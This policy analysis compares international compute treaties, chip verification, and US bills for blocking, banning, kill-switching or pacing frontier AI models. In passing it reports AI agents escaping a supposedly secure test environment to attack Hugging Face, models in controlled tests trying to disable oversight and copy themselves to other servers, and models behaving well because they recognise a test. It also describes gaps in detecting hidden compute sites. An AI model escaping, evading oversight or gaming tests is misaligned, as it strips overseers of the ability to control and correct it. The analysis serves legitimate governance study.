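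Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and factories they could not monitor would stop making the chips. Inspectors would need to watch only a few companies, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

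Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across small sites, or improve AI chips. It prohibits some of this research outright, and that ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing it.

### A council of two members with vetoes

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Either country could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, whose experts would monitor chips and training. The body's director could change the compute limits at once if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

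A government that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the council called for one, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to agree by consensus, and the host would have to accept the inspectors, so China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no country has ever undergone a challenge inspection under the convention. In practice, China and the United States would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which would receive all the technical body's data, and on the threat of restarting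 their own AI programmes.

If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII also allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond past treaties. Neither great power seems likely to comply with the exit condition, because a government that leaves such a treaty probably wants to use its chips.

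### Aguirre's higher caps

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from the powerful AI systems they should manage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits he proposed in 2025. They would ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run one at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.

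Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times MIRI's. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so today's frontier could advance considerably before reaching it. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the difference between the two caps equals nearly four years of progress. But Aguirre's cap is much easier to enforce. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed MIRI's limit in little more than a day, but would need over three years to exceed Aguirre's. A company with a strong enough model could also automate its research without training anything new. Aguirre's cap on running speed covers this danger, while the MIRI draft sets no fixed limit for it.

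Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Each chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. Many phones already have related security features. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that a government could not secretly defeat, and another year or two to retrofit existing chips. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to data centres.

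### Finding the chips and checking their use

| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | New chips, and the owners of most existing ones | Smuggled chips, and the places where known owners keep theirs |
| Satellite images | Sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | Small sites and well-disguised large ones |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Small sites, and large ones that resemble factories |
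| Inspectors and sensors in data centres | Forbidden training at declared sites | Anything at undeclared sites |
| Insiders | Secret projects of any size | Small, loyal teams, and people too frightened to talk |
| Spying and intercepted communications | Large state projects | Projects that keep few records and stay offline |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

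Analysts mostly find data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and normally needs rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

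In Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images of the site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its computing capacity. They identified the buildings likely to hold AI chips by their dense cooling equipment, and could tell from blurred fan blades and water vapour that some were running. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If Huawei had declared 50,000, these images would not have been enough to check the figure, but inspectors inside the buildings could have counted the chips.

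Inspectors would also have to check what the chips at a declared site were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables can make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the work an operator had declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the treaty would require the operator to switch them off.

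Small, undeclared sites are therefore the worst gap. A thousand H100s, costing about $31 million at the 2025 price, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site would be hard to spot even if its owner did not try to hide it.

### Efficiency gains and the ban on research

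Better training methods would widen this gap. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while a more recent estimate is sixfold. If 16 H100s need two years to train a model today, they would need eight months after a year of threefold progress, or four months after a year of sixfold progress. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites would still work as the threshold fell, but finding hidden sites would not.

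Scher and colleagues accept this problem, which is their main reason for proposing to ban research as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments might be unable to monitor them all and would be wrong to try. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

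Research is much harder to police than chips. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI, and anyone who remembers a result can take it abroad. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they think only hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier work. Most researchers want to stay employed and obey the law, so ending the funding and publication of forbidden research would slow it even if some continued in secret. The list of approved methods would also help, because an unfamiliar technique in a declared training run would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

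This would probably slow progress a great deal, but not enough for a treaty meant to last decades. The American government would also face a legal challenge. It has long claimed that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but in 1979 it dropped a case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, that might have tested whether this claim is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech.

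AI systems have also become better researchers since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if this changed, inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models were doing, which would be more invasive and might be impossible. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development. A treaty signed now would need the stricter monitoring that the draft was meant to avoid.

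### Surveillance and force

Even without that monitoring, Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. An American professor might have to explain a project to an official from Beijing. A government could easily use the same powers against dissidents or foreign competitors.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, but think unrestricted development is a bigger threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and conducts extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers and shared control would limit abuse. The argument about a tiny group in control will persuade only people who think superintelligence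 is fairly likely to arrive soon. Anyone who doubts that will see the treaty's surveillance as a certain harm accepted for a speculative benefit. Existing surveillance shows that governments can carry out this kind of monitoring, but gives little reassurance that they wouldn't abuse it.

Article XII, which covers the use of force, would also apply to countries that never signed the treaty. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for a justified attack, but a non-member would have made no such promise and could retaliate. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They state the threat explicitly in the treaty because they think a clear warning deters better than a vague one, and they require any attack to be necessary, proportionate and publicly explained.

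Attacking a nuclear-armed country over a data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. The evidence could also be wrong, since a constant 10-megawatt load might come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The draft requires only "credible evidence", and the council would often review an attack after it had happened. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Force is therefore most plausible against weak countries, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

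### If one country stops and another does not

A country that limits its own AI companies may let another country take the lead. The most powerful systems would still be built, perhaps under a less careful government, and the country that stopped would have less say over their use. Scher and colleagues largely agree, estimating that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want a global treaty, but American legislators are considering limits that would apply long before one existed.

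The drawbacks of a domestic limit depend partly on the size of the American lead over China. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the lead was six to nine months and that the United States had about seven times China's computing capacity. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. Chinese companies publish the files of many of their best models, so within a year anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous capability that American companies had withheld.

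China is much further behind in hardware. According to Cottier and Bye, Horinger is probably one of its largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100s by early 2028. China could make up for smaller sites by building more of them, but it is short of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

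In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this hardware lead, which Parrack puts at nine to one, matters more than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If it slowed down until its rival caught up, it could rebuild a three-month lead in a little over three months (3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3). Parrack adds that a steadier pace may lose less time than it seems, because accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. While it slowed research, the United States could also keep running far more AI systems than China, in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

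This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown means defeat, but it relies on a lead that others can copy. Parrack warns that China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing models or research secrets, or by training its own models on the outputs of American ones. Imitation may also explain why the gap is still only months, since a company that researched 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost a month on it every month. China's shortage of chips mainly limits how many experiments its companies can run and how many users they can serve. It doesn't stop China from training a single strong model, since Horinger, at half its top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, which is enough for some frontier models.

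The hardware lead also depends on American policy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has remote access to foreign computing equivalent to a million H100s this year, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. That could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Other governments could cut off this access because the chips are outside China, but chip sales would be harder to reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

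### What this supports for a short limit and a long one

If American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a complete American halt of three months would use up between a third and half of that lead. Working at half speed for six months would use up the same amount. That loss seems acceptable, especially if companies spent the time protecting their models from theft, and a limit this short does not need China's consent. A year-long halt is much riskier because it could leave American companies three to six months behind. Chinese developers might slow down without new American models to imitate, but a government could not count on that.

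A limit lasting several years would also have to hold up as the hardware race changes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computation per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The forecast is less certain for the 2030s, when Huawei plans to use a new chip design. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

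To last several years, an American limit would need China's agreement and a way to check it, and each government would have to trust the other not to suddenly resume training above it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that even shared export controls are difficult to protect against a member that later changes its mind. Chips that a foreign regulator could switch off might help, but if they take two to five years to develop, governments that may want a long limit would have to start funding them well before agreeing on one.

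## US proposals to block or ban models because of what they can do

Several 2026 proposals would give the United States the legal power to stop a dangerous American model without waiting for a treaty. Some would have an official or a judge decide on each model individually, while others would have Congress specify in advance which capabilities no model may have.

### From transparency to the aviation model

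Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency was no longer enough. He had supported disclosure laws as a way to gather evidence while the risks were unclear, and thought Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, now provided that evidence. He expected biological dangers to follow soon, and perhaps AI systems that act against their developers' wishes not long after.

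Amodei's essay proposes regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, whereas a company could release its model unless the government stepped in.

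Amodei is wary of detailed requirements written in advance. Anthropic found with its own safety policy that unimportant rules can take up 95% of the compliance effort while the rules miss some of the biggest risks. Because a law is much harder to revise than a company's policy, this supports letting a regulator update the tests, but not leaving the consequences of failing them undecided.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework the company published with the essay, says the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The government could block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under the framework, Congress should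 override state laws only if it passed something at least as strong. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

### Anthropic's draft bill

By October Anthropic had turned parts of the framework into a draft bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy, and safety advocates who had welcomed the direction of the June proposal found the text much weaker. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the AI escaping human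 control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June essay, would not be a ground for blocking a model.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, each developer would hire an evaluator from a Commerce Department register, and could pay for the work as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that an evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. That court's orders can normally be appealed to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

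*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would not have to defer to either Commerce or the evaluator. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, even if the evaluator had already found the model dangerous. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, noted that the draft contains no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that no lesser measure could prevent the catastrophe.

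The evidence that reached the judge might be poor. The draft sets no professional standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and gives Commerce no power to set any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator who regularly reported threats would probably lose customers, even if no fee depended on the result. Commerce would have few other sources inside the companies, so a lenient evaluator could prevent a case from starting.

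The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but states could still regulate matters such as child safety. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model for posing a catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

A bipartisan rival to Anthropic's draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was already before Congress. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Like Anthropic's draft, it relies on outside evaluators and would override many state laws, but it sets standards for the evaluators and would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Hashim prefers it overall, though he thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

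### Fifty people and an imminent threat

Anthropic took the two figures from SB 53, where they help determine which risks a company must assess and report. If they are too high for that purpose, officials miss some information. But when the same figures determine whether the government may block a model, setting them too high means that a model officials already believe to be dangerous stays in use.

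The word "imminent" may matter more than either figure. Suppose a model helps would-be terrorists so much that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1% in any month. An attack is not imminent on any particular day, but the chance of at least one within two years is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

A judge might read "imminent" broadly, but the developer's lawyers would argue that a danger spread over years doesn't qualify. The July attack on Hugging Face would also be a difficult case. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites it in criticising the thresholds. The attack fell far short of both figures, so Commerce would have had to prove that the models were about to do something much worse.

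Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended a demanding test, writing that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law must therefore guard against abuse. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, American export controls had forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Mowshowitz, who wants a much stronger blocking power, agrees that this improvised halt did lasting damage to relations with American allies and to confidence in American technology.

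Officials could also abuse such a power just by threatening to use it. A company whose main product depends on one official's goodwill may accept unrelated demands, such as a change in a government contract, to avoid an order. No court would review that bargain, because there would be no order to challenge. A high legal bar for issuing an order makes the threat less credible, which is the best argument for Anthropic's approach.

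Cimino compared the proposed procedure with American law on urgent dangers at work, but that law is much easier to use. A federal court can act when conditions could be expected to kill or seriously harm a worker before ordinary enforcement would remove the danger, and there is no 50-person minimum. The court can also issue a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz points to this procedure and argues that a model should be taken down before the legal argument takes place.

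The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking a harmless model costs $1 billion in lost business and benefits, while leaving a dangerous one in use costs $99 billion. Blocking is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%

A judge who required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would leave one with a 40% chance of being dangerous on the market. Considering only the harm done by blocking would mean never blocking anything. The calculation leaves out political abuse, which could make a low standard of proof harmful in other ways. But a short emergency order would limit both that abuse and the harm from an honest mistake. The Commerce Department could suspend a model for a few days on modest evidence, and would then need a judge's approval to continue. That seems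 better than requiring a full case before any suspension.

Cimino said the power to halt a model should not replace export controls or other national-security powers. But The News International reports that the draft explicitly bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. If Cimino's reading is right, the government could still do what it did in June without meeting the new test. The law would then give companies little protection against arbitrary action, while its own orderly procedure for halting a model would be hard to use.

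Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic had accepted some of the criticism and would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Cimino also thought it was probably time to reconsider the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. Anthropic was still working out whether Amodei's newer ideas about slowing development, including a waiting period between models, could become legislation.

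### Bans written in advance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would reverse the order in Anthropic's draft by requiring developers to get independent safety testing before their systems are used or deployed. It would also ban the most dangerous systems outright. The institute justifies this by citing AI that can enable cyberattacks, could help build chemical and biological weapons, and evades human controls. No federal law currently requires anyone to evaluate these risks before release.

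Requiring tests before a model is used covers more than requiring them only before release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late. But a company has to run a model to test it. A rule on use therefore needs an exception for tests in a secure environment, and July's escape began in an environment that was supposed to be secure.

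An outright ban also needs a way to identify the systems it covers. For cyberattacks, a legislature could use a simulated attack on a company network, as Anterola and colleagues propose, and ban models that succeed more often than a stated rate. But the same skill helps defenders find weaknesses in their own networks, so the ban would also deprive them of a useful tool. Biological weapons are harder to test for, because nobody can safely check whether a model's instructions would produce one. Testers would have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement. A model tested for loss of control might behave well because it recognises the test.

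A broader ban, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, came before Congress in September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

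Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The definition based on human performance is wide because a system only has to match people, and the summary does not specify whether this means average people or leading experts. Models already on sale match most people at many tasks, such as programming, mathematics and translation, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers them. Almost everyone would want to forbid a system that could disempower humanity, as the other definition does, but no test could safely show that a system has this ability. MIRI's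 draft treaty has a similar definition and addresses this problem by also limiting compute, which inspectors can measure.

Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. The pause is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on recognising superintelligence, but its length would depend on how quickly the government hired staff and wrote rules. A president who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured the industry could end it quickly with weak rules.

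A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal contains a simpler prohibition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a company could not deploy a covered model, or publish its files, unless it was complying with a Department of Energy testing programme. Officials could check whether a company had submitted its model much more easily than they could determine whether the model was superintelligent. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers. A ban on untested models would not settle what should happen to a model that did badly on the tests.

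### Who can order a shutdown, and what it stops

Shutdown powers became popular after the summer's escapes. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted development paused. They warn that proposals for a "kill switch" are dangerously unclear about who may use it, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

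| Proposal | Who decides | What justifies action | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent threat to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage | Release or use of a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A dangerous model, with the response depending on severity | Anything from some of a model's abilities to the whole system |
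| Hawley and Blumenthal | Congress, in advance | Failure to take part in federal testing | Deployment, including publication of a model's files |
| Sanders and Casar | Congress, in advance | Human-level ability across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | Development and deployment |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The Department of Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but could issue an order itself, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. This process would be faster than asking a court, but easier to misuse. The bill's range of responses would limit the harm from a mistake, because unsure officials could slow a model down or limit some of its abilities without cutting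 off every customer.

An AI kill switch bill would require companies to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut down the whole system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Building the switch before it is needed is sensible whatever the rules for using it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote the AI Threat Prevention Act, supports the bill partly because advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*). The switch may not work on such a model unless it has been tested against one.

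Even a working kill switch can stop a model only on computers that the company controls. It wouldn't stop stolen copies, or the copies that thousands of other people may be running if the company has published the model's files. For these models the government has to act before release, which favours compulsory testing over an emergency power. When hospitals or banks use a model every day, suddenly shutting it down could itself endanger people. The Kill Switch Act's milder measures would reduce this risk, as would requiring such customers to keep a substitute ready.

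The penalties may also be too small. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the larger fine and still keep 85% of its revenue. Biometric Update says the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies, but that is less than 1% of this company's daily revenue. Amodei's revenue-based fines would better deter a large company. Involving a judge also has a practical advantage, because a court could punish executives who defied its order.

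Two other arrangements let someone outside the federal government decide whether to block a model. California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 call for state safety standards and emergency powers. Because several leading developers have their headquarters in California, the state could act against them directly if Congress did nothing. Anthropic's October draft, if passed unchanged, would prevent the state from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the self-policing agreement that AI executives signed in September, the people who profit from a model decide whether to shut it down.

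### Speed, predictability and error

A fixed ban may save time because nobody has to argue in court about whether a forbidden ability is too dangerous, but someone still has to show that the model has the ability. If the test takes a month, a ban that applies only after a model fails allows a month of use, whereas an official with emergency powers could act on the first day. Banning the use of every model until it passes would prevent this, but it would also delay harmless models by a month. These delays would add up if developers often released small updates that each needed a test.

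Bans are more predictable if they use something a company can measure before it spends its money, as compute limits do. A capability ban with a published test at least lets the company check its model before promising it to customers. Case-by-case blocking gives less warning, and a company might learn of an objection only after customers depend on the product. Past decisions would gradually make the government's judgement easier to predict, but there would be few of them if officials rarely used the power.

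If Congress based a ban on a test that later proved to be a poor guide to risk, the mistake would affect every developer until Congress corrected it. Case-by-case decisions can take account of a model's safeguards and who may use it, and one wrong decision need not affect the next. But they leave more room for lobbying, political favouritism and officials' reluctance to stop a popular product.

Anthropic's October draft has disadvantages of both vague standards and fixed rules. A company cannot easily predict what a judge will consider an imminent threat. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement may arrive in 2027.

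A more workable law would ban the release of untested models, let a regulator update the tests, and allow a short emergency suspension that a court must quickly review. Congress could also ban models outright for having an ability that can be reliably tested and has little legitimate use. Few abilities would qualify at present. Automated AI research would not, because the same ability makes a model useful to scientists and engineers. Blocking a release would also do little to reduce the danger from automated AI research, since a company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

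## Waiting periods and compute caps: limits on how AI is used to build AI

Bans on abilities and on releases are poorly suited to automated AI research, so several proposals in the second half of 2026 would restrict how companies use their models. Some would make a developer wait before using a new model to help develop its successors. Others would limit the share of computing power that a developer may use to make AI more capable. Neither kind of rule requires testing how good a model is at research. An inspector would need to know when the company finished training the model and what it has used its chips for since, but the company still holds those records.

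Meanwhile, AI was taking over more of the companies' own work. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that the days of work AI agents did per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months.

### From an employees' letter to a waiting period

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier ..." (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories asked for tools rather than a particular limit, so people who disagreed about how much to slow down could all sign. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant, which let supporters claim benefits that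 no real mechanism would deliver and opponents attack plans that nobody had made.

Within days of the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested some mechanisms. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, it might be allowed to automate AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

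In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. The essay argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. But since about the summer of 2026, Amodei wrote, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety work.

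The waiting period appears in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first, and calls instead for a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is the use of models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have done for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and the successor would build the next, without any human taking part or understanding the work. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

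The law therefore needs a principled line between these extremes, and Amodei proposes a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

The length of a waiting period is somewhat arbitrary, like other numerical thresholds. But the wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successors, and it limits how quickly one generation can follow another.

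### How much time a wait would gain

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. A little mathematics shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that progress is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. Without a wait, capability grows at a rate *k*. If the model doing the research must always be at least *L* years old, capability grows at a lower rate *r*, where

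r = k × e⁻ʳᴸ

The last factor is the ratio of the older model's capability to the newest model's. If capability would otherwise double every 12 months, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 13 months. If it would otherwise double every month, the wait lengthens the doubling time to two months. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect once the loop speeds up. Real research also depends on people and experiments, which the wait does not restrict, so the actual effect would be smaller.

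The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses it to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates what would happen if, from January 2027, companies could use only 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

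| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
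| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on research computing | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

These figures are model estimates. Lifland's are medians of very wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. The AI Futures Project also wants a much bigger slowdown than Amodei does, and its case looks stronger if the estimated delay is short for the waiting period and long for its own cap.

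The waiting periods are estimated to slow progress only a little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. None of them would gain close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant by itself.

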